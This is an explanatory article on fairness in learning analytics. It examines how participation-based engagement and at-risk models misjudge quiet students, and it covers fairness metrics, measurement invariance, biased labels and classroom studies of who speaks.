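# Fairness of learning analytics built on participation signals, and the students it overlooks

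## Learning analytics, engagement and participation signals

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about students in order to understand or improve their learning. Schools and universities use it, among other purposes, to estimate how engaged students are from what a computer can record, such as logins, clicks, forum posts, submitted work, spoken turns and sometimes whether a student is facing a camera. Students differ in how much of their learning leaves a record. A system that counts activity may well rate a student who opens every page of the course site but understands little of it above one who learns from a printed textbook and says nothing in seminars. Such errors are unfair when they affect some kinds of student more than others.

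The Society for Learning Analytics Research, the field's professional body, adopted a new official definition of learning analytics in August 2026. The 2011 definition covered measuring, collecting, analysing and reporting data about learners. In *Reimagining Learning Analytics*, Manly, Divjak and colleagues (2026) added that the resulting insights should be "theoretically relevant and actionable". The word "actionable" matters here because it means that a teacher or adviser should be able to act on what the data show about a student.

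### A Moodle plugin that counts activity

Moodle is open-source software that universities use to run course websites. In 2012 a team led by Phillip Dawson at Monash University in Australia released an add-on for it, the Moodle Engagement Analytics Plugin, meant to show teachers quickly which students were at risk. The documentation on Moodle's site describes three indicators, each running from 0 (no risk) to 1 (maximum risk). The login indicator is highest for a student who has never logged in and drops with frequent visits and time spent in the course. The forum indicator is highest for a student who has neither read nor written a post. The assessment indicator covers only work that is past its due date, and rises with missing and late submissions. Teachers can adjust the thresholds within each indicator, such as how many logins are enough, and choose how much each indicator counts. The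 plugin combines the weighted scores into one percentage and colours it from green to red.

A student might submit everything on time (assessment risk 0), log in once a week to download the readings (login risk, say, 0.7) and never open the forum (forum risk 1). If the teacher weights assessment at 50%, logins at 30% and the forum at 20%, the student's total risk is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 41%. With weights of 10%, 60% and 30%, the same student's total risk is 72%.

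In the plugin's favour, teachers can see how it works, and the documentation recommends a low forum weight for courses that hold their discussions face to face. The original version also took no action itself, such as sending emails, and left any follow-up to someone who knew the student. But its ratings depend heavily on the weights and limits the teacher sets. Johnston, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *A real-time metric of online engagement monitoring*, describe such limits as often arbitrary and lacking theoretical justification. *Knowledge acquisition for learning analytics* (2016) supports this criticism on a small scale. The researchers asked one teacher in each of three courses to choose settings, then compared the resulting risk ratings with final grades. In two of the courses, students with better grades tended to have higher risk ratings on the login indicator, the reverse of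 what was intended. One teacher had also unknowingly switched off the assessment indicator by entering zero for the maximum number of days late.

Even with better settings, the plugin would be more useful in some courses than in others. In *Validating the effectiveness of the Moodle Engagement Analytics Plugin*, Liu, Froissard and colleagues (2015) ran it on past data from three courses in different disciplines. They found differences in how well it predicted performance, which they traced to how much of each course took place in Moodle. The plugin is old, and de Raadt (2015), in *Engagement analytics*, a review in Moodle's plugin directory, listed support only for versions 2.2 to 2.7. But its logic of counts, limits and a colour is still a convenient model of how such systems work.

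### What the counts stand for

The plugin has "engagement" in its name but outputs "risk", which is different. Engagement is a student's involvement in learning. Researchers usually follow *School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004) in dividing it into three parts. Behavioural engagement is what a student visibly does, such as attending and completing tasks. Emotional engagement includes reactions such as interest and boredom. Cognitive engagement is the mental effort of planning, using strategies and keeping track of one's own understanding.

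A participation signal is a recorded act that a system treats as a sign of engagement. Some signals measure volume, such as clicks, logins, hours online or the number of different resources opened. Others measure timing, such as how soon a student opens new material or how regularly they study. All of these signals are behavioural. A student who is thinking hard and one who has left the room can both show no activity in the log. Johnston and colleagues, who work with such data, concede that it is difficult to tell whether any given log measure captures the engagement it is meant to represent.

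An engagement classifier is a rule or trained model that turns participation signals into a judgement about a student's current state. Swansea University's *my engagement user guide* describes one in everyday use, which places each student in one of six categories, from High to None, based on the last 30 days. Faculty or the university's visa compliance staff can contact students in the bottom three categories.

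An at-risk model, by contrast, predicts which students will fail, drop out or need help. Moodle now includes one, called "Students at risk of dropping out". *moodle analytics*, a guide to these functions, describes a machine-learning component behind the predictions and a way for instructors to message the students the model identifies. Developers train such a model on data from past students whose outcomes they know. The known outcome is the label, the answer they use to train or test a model. For an at-risk model the label is typically a final grade or a record of dropout, while for an engagement classifier it might be an observer's rating of how involved the student was.

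The distinction between engagement and achievement affects what counts as an error. A disengaged student who already knows the material may pass comfortably, and a student who works every evening may fail. An engagement classifier that labels the second student engaged is right, but an at-risk model that predicts the same student will pass is wrong. In practice, engagement and achievement are often conflated. Johnston and colleagues built a weekly engagement score from log data alone, then judged it partly by how well it predicted grades. They reasoned that engagement and achievement go together, so a good measure of engagement should correlate with achievement. This is a sensible check of how the score performs on average, but it cannot show whether the score misjudges a minority of students who learn in some other way.

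### False flags and misses

A flag marks a student whom a model classifies as disengaged or at risk. The model can flag a student who doesn't need help or fail to flag one who does. Suppose an at-risk model runs on a class of 100 students, 20 of whom need help.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need help | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Doing well | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

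The false flag rate is the share of students doing well whom the model flags, here 12 of 80, or 15%. The miss rate is the share of students needing help whom it does not flag, here 6 of 20, or 30%. For an engagement classifier, the rows would read "disengaged" and "engaged", and the arithmetic would be the same. Overall accuracy is 82%, but this figure does not show either rate. A model that flagged nobody would be 80% accurate in this class and miss every student needing help.

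The false flag rate differs from the share of flags that are false, which here is 12 of 26, or 46%. That share rises sharply when few students are in trouble. In one statistics course that Johnston and colleagues studied, 4 of 168 students failed. A model with the error rates in the table would have flagged about three of those four and about 25 students who passed.

Wrongly flagging a student and missing one who is struggling can both do harm. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, note that instructors may expect less of students whom a model has flagged and treat them in ways that lower their performance. When a model misses a struggling student, help goes to somebody else. Published audits usually use the term "false positives", whose meaning depends on which prediction the researchers call positive. For Kizilcec and Lee it is dropout, so a false positive is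 a student wrongly flagged as at risk. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems under vendors' control, uses success as the positive prediction, so its false positives are struggling students whom the model missed.

### Measures of fairness between groups

A fairness audit tests whether a model's errors or predictions differ between groups of students. Audits of student models repeatedly use five measures, three of which compare simple proportions. In the formulas, A and B are two groups, and Pr(flag | …) is the proportion that the model flags among the students described after the bar.

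Equal flag rates, or demographic parity, require the model to flag the same share of each group:

Pr(flag | A) = Pr(flag | B).

Equal error rates, or equalised odds, require the same false flag rate and the same miss rate in both groups:

A system that flags students for help has equal error rates across groups A and B if students who are doing well are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, and students who need help are equally likely to go unflagged in both.

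Calibration requires a risk score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Of the students with a score of 0.3, three in ten should turn out to need help, in each group:

Pr(needs help | score = s, A) = Pr(needs help | score = s, B) = s.

When the model gives only a flag and no score, the corresponding condition is that flags are right equally often in both groups. Kizilcec and Lee show that this can guarantee little. Suppose a quarter of the men in a course and half of the women will drop out. A model could flag every man and only a handful of women, chosen so that a quarter of those women will drop out. Its flags would then be right a quarter of the time in both groups, but all the men would receive support and nearly all the women who need it would go without.

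The other two measures take in the whole range of a model's scores. Most models give each student a number between 0 and 1 and flag those above a threshold. Lower the threshold, and the model catches more of the students who need help, at the price of more false flags. A ROC curve is the line that traces this exchange, with the false flag rate along the bottom and the share of needy students caught up the side. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, draw one curve for each group and measure the area between the two. They named this measure ABROCA, for Absolute Between-ROC Area:

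ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt.

The measure is zero when the two groups' curves are identical. Because it uses the absolute difference between the curves, an advantage for one group at high thresholds doesn't cancel an advantage for the other at low ones. In a single online business course, five dropout models produced values between 0.013 and 0.043 when men were compared with women, though chance alone can produce a value above zero. The curves for one of these models crossed at four points, and an auditor who happened to test for equal error rates at one of those points would have found no disparity.

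Verger, Lallé and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, set the errors aside and compare the predicted scores themselves. Their Model Absolute Density Distance (MADD) rounds the scores into narrow steps, takes the proportion of each group at each step, and adds up the differences:

MADD = Σₖ |d_A,ₖ − d_B,ₖ|,

where d_A,ₖ is the proportion of group A at step k. If half of group A scores 0.2 and half 0.6, while everyone in group B scores 0.6, the MADD is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It runs from 0, when the model spreads its scores identically over both groups, to 2, when the groups share no score at all.

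These measures can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. An example is the model from the earlier table applied to a second group, in which 40 of 100 students need help, with both error rates equal across the two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need help | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| False flag rate | 15% | 15% |
| Students flagged | 26 | 37 |
| Share of flags that are right | 54% | 76% |

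The model has the same error rates in both groups, but it flags a larger share of group B, and a flagged student there is much more likely to need help. To match group B's 37 flags, it would have to flag eleven more students in group A, at most six of whom need help. If both groups contained the same share of students in need, equal error rates would also produce equal flag rates, and a flag would be equally strong evidence in each group. When the shares differ, no ordinary model can satisfy such conditions together, according to general proofs cited by Kizilcec and Lee. They argue that the choice between the conditions should depend on how the prediction is used. In their view, equal flag rates suit cases where a flag brings a penalty, such as academic probation, while measures that take the true outcome into account are better for allocating extra help.

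ABROCA and MADD can also disagree. Suppose a model ranks students equally well within two groups but scores every student in the group that posts less 0.2 too high. The ranking within that group doesn't change, so neither does its ROC curve, and ABROCA stays at zero. But at any fixed threshold the model flags more students in that group, and MADD rises. MADD doesn't account for which students need help, so it also rises when the groups differ in need and the model reflects that difference correctly.

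No measure in this list can establish whether the label or the signal means the same thing in both groups. For signals, this condition is called measurement invariance, which means that students with equal engagement produce the same signal on average, whatever group they belong to.

### Four kinds of invisibility

A quiet student is one who speaks or posts little, whether or not they are engaged. A system can overlook quiet students, and others whose learning does not match the records, in four ways.

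A student is *misread* when they are flagged despite being engaged or doing well. The student who downloads materials every week but never opens the forum is at risk of being misread under the Moodle plugin, especially if the teacher has given logins a heavy weight. Verger and colleagues consider it plausible that students with disabilities could also be misread, because the data used to train a model may not capture how they work with course material, but they do not measure this.

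A *missed* student is one who is struggling but receives no flag. A student who spends time on the course site every day, reads every forum post, writes many posts and replies, and submits on time has a risk of zero on all three of the plugin's original indicators, however poor their work, because none of the indicators includes marks. Liu, Froissard and colleagues (2015) added an indicator for grades in *An enhanced learning analytics plugin for Moodle*, after interviewing the staff who were to use the tool.

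The same paper describes *unrecorded* students, those for whom a system has no usable data. Most student work at the authors' university went through Turnitin, a separate submission service that the original plugin did not detect. Software that counts missing activity as no activity misreads these students. Researchers often delete the incomplete rows instead, which leaves the students out of the model's training data. Verger and colleagues removed students who had withdrawn from their courses, 24% of the data, and another 4% who lacked a poverty measure. Withdrawals are hard to classify when the task is to predict who passes, but students who withdraw are among those an early warning is meant to help. Johnston and colleagues excluded everyone with a final or exam grade of zero, reasoning that a zero usually meant the student had missed the exam. Kizilcec and Lee add that missing data may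 be more common among non-traditional students, so deletion may exclude more of them.

*Uncounted* students have data, and may have been flagged, but belong to no group that the audit tests. Gardner and colleagues inferred gender from first names and dropped learners whose names were ambiguous. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that estimate what students know, compares only groups with at least 20 students and 200 recorded answers in the test data. This is a reasonable guard against noise, but it leaves the smallest groups unexamined. Merging categories can also shrink the measured gap. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), a difference in error rates on a dropout dataset fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in one comparison of a single category with all the others combined.

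Fairness audits rarely count quiet students as a group, because they compare students by gender, ethnicity, disability or income, and universities don't record who speaks. A model could wrongly flag quiet men and quiet women at the same high rate and still pass an audit by gender. The fairness formulas don't require these categories. Kizilcec and Lee note that researchers can define groups to suit the application, and cite an audit that compared fast learners with slow ones. An auditor with an independent measure of engagement could compare talkative students with quiet ones in the same way.

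## How a participation signal produces unfair classifications

Two students can be equally engaged and still get different participation scores because one of them habitually says more. In the terms of *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), engagement is a construct, something people can't observe directly and have to infer. A count of forum posts is one operationalisation of engagement, meaning a concrete rule for turning the idea into a number. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come directly from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation, and that computer scientists often miss this because they treat the number as the construct. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), which builds on this framework, mentions predicting clickthrough rates to infer attention. Universities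 similarly use logins and page views to infer engagement.

### Baseline, slope and noise

A simple measurement model separates the parts of a score:

signal = group baseline + slope × engagement + noise.

The baseline is the average score of students in a group who are not engaged at all. The slope is the number of points that each unit of engagement adds. Noise is everything else that changes a score, such as a week of illness or a tutor who asked more questions than usual.

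Measurement invariance holds if the slope and the baseline are the same in every group. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* that psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, check these in order. Equal slopes, or metric invariance, mean that an extra unit of engagement adds the same number of points to the score in each group. Equal baselines, or scalar invariance, mean that the scale has the same zero point in each group. The strictest version also requires equal noise, and Lai and colleagues note that real tests do not commonly meet it.

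Psychometricians also look for the problem in single test questions, where they call it differential item functioning. *FairTree* (2026) gives the example of a question that is harder for women than for men of equal ability. A count of forum posts could have the same problem if quiet students score lower on it than equally engaged students who like to write.

### A class of 1,000 students

In an invented class of 1,000 students, 800 are talkative and 200 are quiet, and 75% of each group are engaged. The baseline, which is the average score of students who are not engaged, is 8 for talkative students and 5 for quiet ones. Engagement adds 4 points in both groups, so engaged students average 12 if they are talkative and 9 if they are quiet. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the system flags every score below 10.

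The limit of 10 is one standard deviation below the average for engaged talkative students and half a standard deviation above the average for engaged quiet students. If both groups follow a bell curve, 16% of the talkative students and 69% of the quiet students fall below the limit.

| | Students | Average score | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative, engaged | 600 | 12 | 95 | 16% |
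| Quiet, engaged | 150 | 9 | 104 | 69% |
| Talkative, disengaged | 200 | 8 | 168 | 84% |
| Quiet, disengaged | 50 | 5 | 50 | 99% |

The system produces about 199 false flags, and 104 of them are for quiet students, who make up a fifth of the class. It classifies 84% of talkative students correctly but only 48% of quiet ones. Because the quiet group is small, overall accuracy is still 77%.

The same score also means different things in the two groups. A student with a score of 9 has about a 52% chance of being engaged if they are talkative and about a 96% chance if they are quiet. An adviser who sees only the score can't tell which probability applies.

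Deleting the group variable from the database doesn't change any student's score or flag, because the rule never used that variable. (Trials would be needed to find out whether removing group information has disadvantages of its own.) Moving the single limit doesn't solve the problem either. A limit of about 8 produces the fewest errors in the whole class, and a model trained on the scores alone would end up near it. The false flag rates would then be 2% for talkative students and 31% for quiet ones, and the system would miss half of the disengaged talkative students.

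More data can make the classifications less fair, because averaging reduces noise without changing the baseline. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the limits of averaging with height. Repeated measurements with an unbiased ruler converge on a person's true height, but on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove that difference. In the invented class, if the noise is independent from week to week, averaging four weeks of scores halves the standard deviation of the noise to 1. The false flag rate then drops from 16% to 2% for talkative students but rises from 69% to 84% for quiet students. The quiet students' true average is below the limit, so with less noise fewer of them score above it by chance.

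A separate limit of 7 for quiet students equalises the error rates. Their limit is now 3 points lower, as their scores are, so the system wrongly flags 16% of engaged students and misses 16% of disengaged students in both groups. False flags on quiet students fall from 104 to 24, but the system now misses about 8 of the 50 disengaged quiet students, where before it missed almost none.

In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) remark that separate limits for different groups are widely considered unfair and may be illegal. But they are discussing tests whose scores already mean the same thing in each group, so separate limits give equally able people unequal chances. In the invented class, the single limit treats equally engaged students unequally.

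The harder problem is setting the second limit in practice, because a university has to know which students are quiet and how much lower their baseline is, and it can't tell either from a low score. Statistical methods can find groups that nobody has recorded, but according to *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), the established ones need a fixed set of anchor items, which are questions that work the same way for everyone and so keep scores comparable across groups. A university that has only counts of visible activity has no obvious anchor. Another option is to track each student's progress from a personal baseline instead of against a preset standard, as Wise and Li (2024) suggest in *Exploring Strength- and Growth-Based Learning Analytics*. Comparing a student's engagement score with their own earlier scores would cancel a constant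 3-point difference, but it would miss a student who was disengaged from the first week, because that student's score never drops.

### When engagement barely shows in the signal

Changing the limit cannot correct for a difference in slope, where engagement raises some students' scores less than others'. Suppose instead that disengaged quiet students score 8, like disengaged talkative students, but that engagement raises a quiet student's score by only 1 point instead of 4. These might be students who respond to an interesting topic by reading more at home. Engaged quiet students average 9, as before, so a limit of 10 still wrongly flags 69% of them. Lowering their limit to 7 reduces this to 16%, but the system then misses 69% of the disengaged ones. A limit of 8.5 makes both error rates 40%. The two averages are so close that the score is a poor guide to whether a quiet student is engaged,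 and only a different signal would fix this.

An auditor can't conclude from unequal error rates alone that the baseline or slope differs. Borsboom and colleagues prove that even a test that satisfies measurement invariance will generally have unequal error rates when the groups differ in how much they have of whatever the test measures. Their proof assumes a straight-line relationship and bell-shaped distributions. The rates differ because most errors happen to people near the borderline, and one group may have more of those people than the other. In an example adapted from their paper, every student in two groups is engaged, and in both groups a system wrongly flags 16% of moderately engaged students and 2% of strongly engaged ones. If 80% of the first group are moderately engaged and 80% of the second group are strongly engaged, the overall false flag rates are 13% and 5%. In the class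 of 1,000, the two groups are equally engaged, so the whole gap comes from the baseline.

Checking that a score predicts grades equally well in both groups doesn't show that the signal is unbiased either. Borsboom and colleagues cite proofs by the psychometrician Roger Millsap that, outside some unusual cases, equal prediction and measurement invariance can't both hold when the groups differ in the attribute. If the groups do differ, equal prediction may instead be evidence that the signal is biased.

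Researchers rarely work out how a failure of invariance affects individual decisions. In 2004, Millsap and Kwok published a method for doing this, which compares a test's error rates with and without invariance. Lai and colleagues illustrate it with school counsellors who use one questionnaire cut-off for both native English speakers and English learners to find the 25% of students most in need of counselling for depression. Of the 79 articles they found that cited the method and tested invariance on real data, only one had done the calculation. Lai and Zhang (2021) describe how this leaves test users unsure whether to remove two questions that they have learned work differently across ethnic groups.

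The calculation matters because biases in several items can cancel out. In an index that combines posts and logins, a student who rarely posts but logs in every evening may get a roughly accurate score. A student who learns from printed books scores too low on both items.

### Labels that share the bias

All the error rates above assume that we know which students are really engaged. In practice, an auditor needs labels, and these may come from a person who makes the same mistake as the system. Suppose an observer rates the 1,000 students and also treats low participation as disengagement, labeling everyone who scores below 10 "disengaged". An auditor then compares the system's flags with these labels.

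| | True engagement as the label | Observer's rating as the label |
|---|---|---|
| False flag rate, talkative | 16% | 0% |
| False flag rate, quiet | 69% | 0% |
| Miss rate, talkative | 16% | 0% |
| Miss rate, quiet | under 1% | 0% |
| Labelled disengaged, talkative | 25% | 33% |
| Labelled disengaged, quiet | 25% | 77% |

The system now looks perfectly accurate for both groups, with equal error rates, no wrong flags, and an ABROCA of zero. The two measures that don't use the label still show a difference. The system flags 33% of talkative students and 77% of quiet ones, which gives a MADD of about 0.88 if flags are treated as scores of 0 and 1. But according to the observer, quiet students are disengaged far more often, so the auditor has good reason to think the difference is real.

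The auditor has only each student's group, flag and label. In one possible class, 77% of quiet students are disengaged, and both the observer and the system are right. In another, 25% are disengaged, and both are wrong about the same 104 students. The two classes produce exactly the same data, so no statistic calculated from those data can tell them apart.

The observer can hide the system's error without sharing all of it. Suppose the observer labels everyone correctly except the 104 engaged quiet students whom the system wrongly flags, and recognises only one in ten of those as engaged. By the observer's labels, about 57 quiet students are engaged, and the system has flagged about 10 of them. The measured false flag rate is then 18%, although the true rate is 69%. Because 18% is close to the 16% for talkative students, many auditors would pass the system.

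Jacobs and Wallach warn of this problem in criminal justice. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests, but that agreement gives "a false sense of security", because none of them accounts for crimes that lead to no arrest or for arrests of innocent people.

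Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, show that making a model fair with respect to a poor label can leave much of the unfairness in place. They used US healthcare data, in which an algorithm had treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. When they corrected the cost predictions for race, the gap between Black and white patients in the number of chronic conditions narrowed only slightly. It shrank much further when they treated eight measures, including cost, blood pressure and chronic conditions, as imperfect signs of a patient's underlying health. At the same estimated level of health, costs differed by about 22% between the two groups.

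The best available argument for combining several measures of engagement comes from medicine, where the method is used to combine measures of health. It assumes that, among people with the same true health, errors in one measure are unrelated to errors in another. Learning data may not meet this assumption, because logins, clicks and posts all count visible online activity. All three are too low for a student who works offline, and a statistical model would attribute the shared shortfall to low engagement. To be useful, an extra measure must be open to errors with different causes, as a private conversation with the student or a learning diary might be.

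### Busy students who go unnoticed

A high baseline causes the opposite error. The system in the example misses about 32 of the 200 disengaged talkative students, but fewer than one of the 50 disengaged quiet students. The miss rate would be much higher for a group that scored 3 points above the talkative students at every level of engagement. These students would average 11 when disengaged, so a limit of 10 would miss 69% of them, the same rate at which it wrongly flags engaged quiet students.

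Such a student might click through every page to keep a high score, or post short replies to everyone out of habit. Other students are active because they are struggling. A student who doesn't understand a topic may reopen the same page six times, retake the practice quiz and ask three questions on the forum. An engagement classifier is right not to flag this student as disengaged, but a university makes a mistake if it uses that result to decide who gets help. Raising or lowering the threshold, or setting a separate one, would not help this student, because struggling raises the signal. The system needs some information about what the student has understood, as did the Moodle plugin, which could give an active student with poor marks a risk of zero.

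Which students are worse off therefore depends on what follows a flag. If a flag leads to an offer of good tutoring, quiet students in the example receive more than their share, and talkative but disengaged students miss out. If it leads to a warning or a report to the authorities who check student visas, quiet students are worse off.

### How use could amplify the error

So far the errors have been fixed. Once teachers act on flags, the errors could grow, in the following steps.

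1. The system flags an engaged quiet student. This follows from the arithmetic whenever the student's baseline is lower and the limit is the same for everyone.
2. A teacher sees the flag and expects less of the student. This is conjecture for flags based on participation. Kizilcec and Lee raise it as a possibility for risk predictions, and Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, assert that "at-risk" labels become self-fulfilling prophecies, but they don't measure the effect.
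3. The teacher calls on the student less often, or gives attention that the student doesn't want, such as sudden questions in front of the class. This is also conjecture.
4. The student withdraws and participates less. This is conjecture too, and some students would respond in the opposite way.
5. The student's score drops, and another flag becomes more likely. This is arithmetic again, provided that step 4 has happened. If engaged quiet students come to average 8 instead of 9, the false flag rate rises from 69% to 84%, or about 126 of the 150.
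6. Developers train the next model on the new records. Whether they do so varies between systems, and a fixed rule such as the Moodle plugin's does not learn from data at all. If the new labels come from teachers who have seen the flags, the labels are likely to share the system's bias. That last point is conjecture, but it is the most worrying one, because an audit would then show the model improving.

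The chain can also break if an adviser meets the student, finds that they have read everything, and dismisses the flag. If the university records that correction as a label, the next model will have better data. Friendly attention might also lead a student to speak more. A university could test the disputed steps by showing teachers the flags for only a random half of its flagged students and comparing how much the two halves participate later in the term. Withholding flags raises an ethical problem if they bring useful help, but a university that introduces a system gradually will have such a comparison group anyway.

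### Whether an accurate system can be unjust

Some critics think correcting the errors would not address the main problem. Madaio and colleagues argue that comparing a model's performance between groups is an inadequate test of justice, because a system can perform equally well for everyone and still enforce an unjust standard. Their clearest example is automated proctoring software, which watches students for suspicious behaviour during remote exams. Even if it detected faces and movements equally well in every group, it would still depend on someone's idea of normal behaviour. Students who are disabled or neurodivergent, or who have a child in the room, may be unable to behave that way.

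Madaio and colleagues apply a similar argument to classroom discussion. Drawing on the writer bell hooks, they suggest that in many university classrooms white male students feel more comfortable volunteering and may get more chances to speak. Technology that counts contributions, or awards points for them, would carry that pattern into the students' records. The researchers present this as a hypothetical, not a finding, but if it is right, a more accurate microphone would only record the inequality more accurately.

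Uttamchandani and Quick argue in *An Introduction to Fairness, Absence of Bias, and Equity in Learning Analytics* that "less biased" designs are not "neutral" ones, and that a learning analytics system always supports some ways of participating and works against others. Wise and Li add that tools meant to bring all students to the same outcome focus on what some of them lack, and that such comparisons can make students anxious and lead them to question whether they belong. Both groups of critics cite Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo, who have written about how institutions store, share and reuse student data and about the ethics of allocating support by automated prediction, which would be concerns even if every prediction were correct.

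Much of this disagreement depends on whether speaking is part of engagement or only a sign of it. In a language course, speaking is much of what students are there to learn, so a teacher could reasonably say that a silent student is not fully engaged. That claim would be hard to defend in a statistics lecture. The 69% in the example counts as an error rate only if one has already decided that a silent student can be engaged, which is a value judgment that cannot be settled by calculation. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such questions openly as questions of value, because hiding them in mathematics makes it harder for the people affected by the system to take part.

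The reply to the critics is that nobody can establish the size of the harm, or reduce it reliably, without measuring errors. Interviews can show that a system has misjudged particular students, but not whether it misjudges 16% of a group or 69%, or whether a new limit has helped. Abandoning the system would not remove the problem, because teachers also misjudge quiet pupils, usually without any record of the error. The critics accept part of this. Madaio and colleagues say that identifying differences in performance may be a good start, and their own case relies on such measurements, including evidence that hate-speech detectors wrongly flag text more often when it contains LGBTQ-related terms. Uttamchandani and Quick regard fair algorithms as the minimum. They also see a use for participation data in examining classrooms instead of rating students, by showing where some students rarely get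 to speak.

The reply makes a convincing case for measuring errors, but it doesn't answer the objection about who decides what engagement is. An auditor can at least make that choice visible by reporting results under both definitions. In the invented class, the false flag rate for quiet students is 0% if low participation counts as disengagement and 69% if it does not. A university that saw both figures would know how much its system's apparent accuracy depended on the definition.

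## Classroom and interview studies of quiet students

Most students in real university lectures are quiet, compared with one in five in the invented class of 1,000. In *Female In-Class Participation and Performance Increase with More Female Peers*, Bailey and colleagues (2020) observed 34 life sciences classes at a private American university, most of them three times. On average, fewer than a third of the students spoke even once. A system that used speaking as its main sign of engagement would rate most of a typical lecture hall as disengaged, so it matters who speaks and what the other students are doing.

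### Who speaks

Most counts of who speaks in class have been by gender. Eddy, Brownell and Wenderoth (2014), in *Gender Gaps in Achievement and Participation in Multiple Introductory Biology Classrooms*, used data from 23 large classes at one American research university. Women made up about 60% of the students but less than 40% of those heard answering questions the instructor put to the whole class. They were about as likely as men to ask questions.

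Ballen, Aguillon and colleagues (2019), in *Smaller classes promote equitable student participation in STEM*, express such gaps as a ratio:

ratio = (women's share of turns ÷ women's share of the class) ÷ (men's share of turns ÷ men's share of the class).

A ratio of 1 means a woman is as likely to speak as a man. The biology figures give a ratio of at most (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.60 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.44. Ballen and colleagues recorded more than 5,300 exchanges in 44 science courses at six universities in the United States, Egypt and Norway, and found no such gap on average. The mean ratio was 1.03 for answers that students volunteered without first talking to a neighbour.

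That average can mislead because ratios don't average symmetrically. If women speak twice as often as men in one course (2) and half as often in another (0.5), the average is 1.25, although the two gaps are equal and opposite. The ratio also varied widely between courses, with a standard deviation of 0.92, and 32 of the 44 courses were at the University of Minnesota. More informatively, class size predicted the ratio better than the instructor's gender, the proportion of women in the room or the level of the course. The estimated ratio was about 0.5 lower in a class of 150 than in a class of 50.

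*Gender Differences in the Amount and Type of Student Participation* (2022), a study of medical teaching, supports the same conclusion. In large in-person classes, women asked questions at 0.44 times the men's rate and answered them at 0.28 times, while small classes showed no such gap. The following year, classes met online. Women in large classes asked questions about as often as men and answered them at 0.67 times the men's rate, and women in small classes asked more questions than men. The two years had different students, so the move online may not explain the change.

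In the terms of the measurement model, women's baseline for spoken turns seems to be lower than men's in a lecture hall but about equal in a seminar. This complicates the design of an engagement score, because a university that set a separate limit for women based on the lecture figures would introduce an error into the scores for its small classes.

These studies provide much less evidence about race, first language or disability. Eddy and colleagues had the registrar's records of race and ethnicity, but used them to study exam achievement. The difficulty is partly practical. In Aguillon and colleagues' *Gender Differences in Student Participation in an Active-Learning Classroom* (2020), observers guessed each speaker's gender from appearance and voice, and could not match the speakers to what students had reported about themselves. Observers would have even less chance of guessing who is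 dyslexic or who grew up speaking another language. Transcription software may not fill the gap, since speech recognition also makes errors.

### Volunteering and being called on

A student who never speaks may have had a hand up for half the lesson without being called on. Bailey and colleagues sent pairs of observers, one man and one woman, to record on a seating map which students raised their hands and which ones the instructor called on. Men spoke more overall, but women spoke more in classes where the instructor called on most raised hands, and in classes that more women attended. The reason is unclear, but perhaps some students take longer to raise a hand and miss their chance when the instructor picks the first one.

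Calling on groups at random can still leave students to decide who speaks. Aguillon and colleagues observed 40 lectures of an introductory biology course over two years and sorted 414 exchanges into seven types. In one type, small groups discussed a question, the instructor picked a group at random, and the group chose its own spokesperson. Men were still over-represented among these speakers in the second year, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.02, before any correction for the number of tests). The largest and most consistent gap came when the instructor asked for volunteers after group discussion, where men spoke more than their numbers would predict in both years.

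Among younger pupils, who speaks depends in large part on the teacher's choices. In *Silent students and the patterns of their participation in classroom talk*, Sedova and Navratilova (2020) filmed lessons in two ninth-grade classes and followed eight silent students, four with high marks and four with low. The teachers often called on the high achievers, who then gave extended answers, while the low achievers participated differently. Rudasill and Rimm-Kaufman (2009) observed that first-grade teachers approached shy children less often than others, and that shy children also approached their teachers less. A count of spoken turns therefore partly reflects the teacher's behavior, and two equally reticent pupils can have quite different totals because one is known for having the answer.

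### Reasons for staying silent

Severe, Stalnaker and colleagues (2024), in *To participate or not to participate*, interviewed 19 students at the same university as Bailey's team. Professors had named students in the top or bottom fifth of their courses for performance and for participation, and the interviewer did not know who belonged to which category. Ten of the students interviewed were low participators, and seven of those ten were high performers. The researchers sought out such students and interviewed whoever accepted, so these numbers don't show how common quiet high performers are. The interviews do show that such students exist and can explain why they rarely participate.

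The students gave several reasons for staying quiet, not only shyness. Seven of the 19 feared that classmates would judge them. Seven held back because they didn't want to use up class time that others might need. Thirteen brought up class size, and nearly all of these spoke more in small classes. Melanie (the names are pseudonyms) felt no need to ask questions when she already understood the material, whereas Matt was often too lost to ask one, yet both would have a participation count of zero. Shannon, who had been too scared to raise her hand and let things that confused her go by, is the sort of student an early-warning system is supposed to find.

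Several students first described their silence as part of their character and later retracted this. Olivia called herself a quiet person who disliked attention, but when asked about particular classes, she said she spoke more in religion courses, where professors invited people to share experiences. This is a problem for giving each student a personal baseline, because Olivia's would differ by course, and a drop in her score might only mean that she had changed her timetable.

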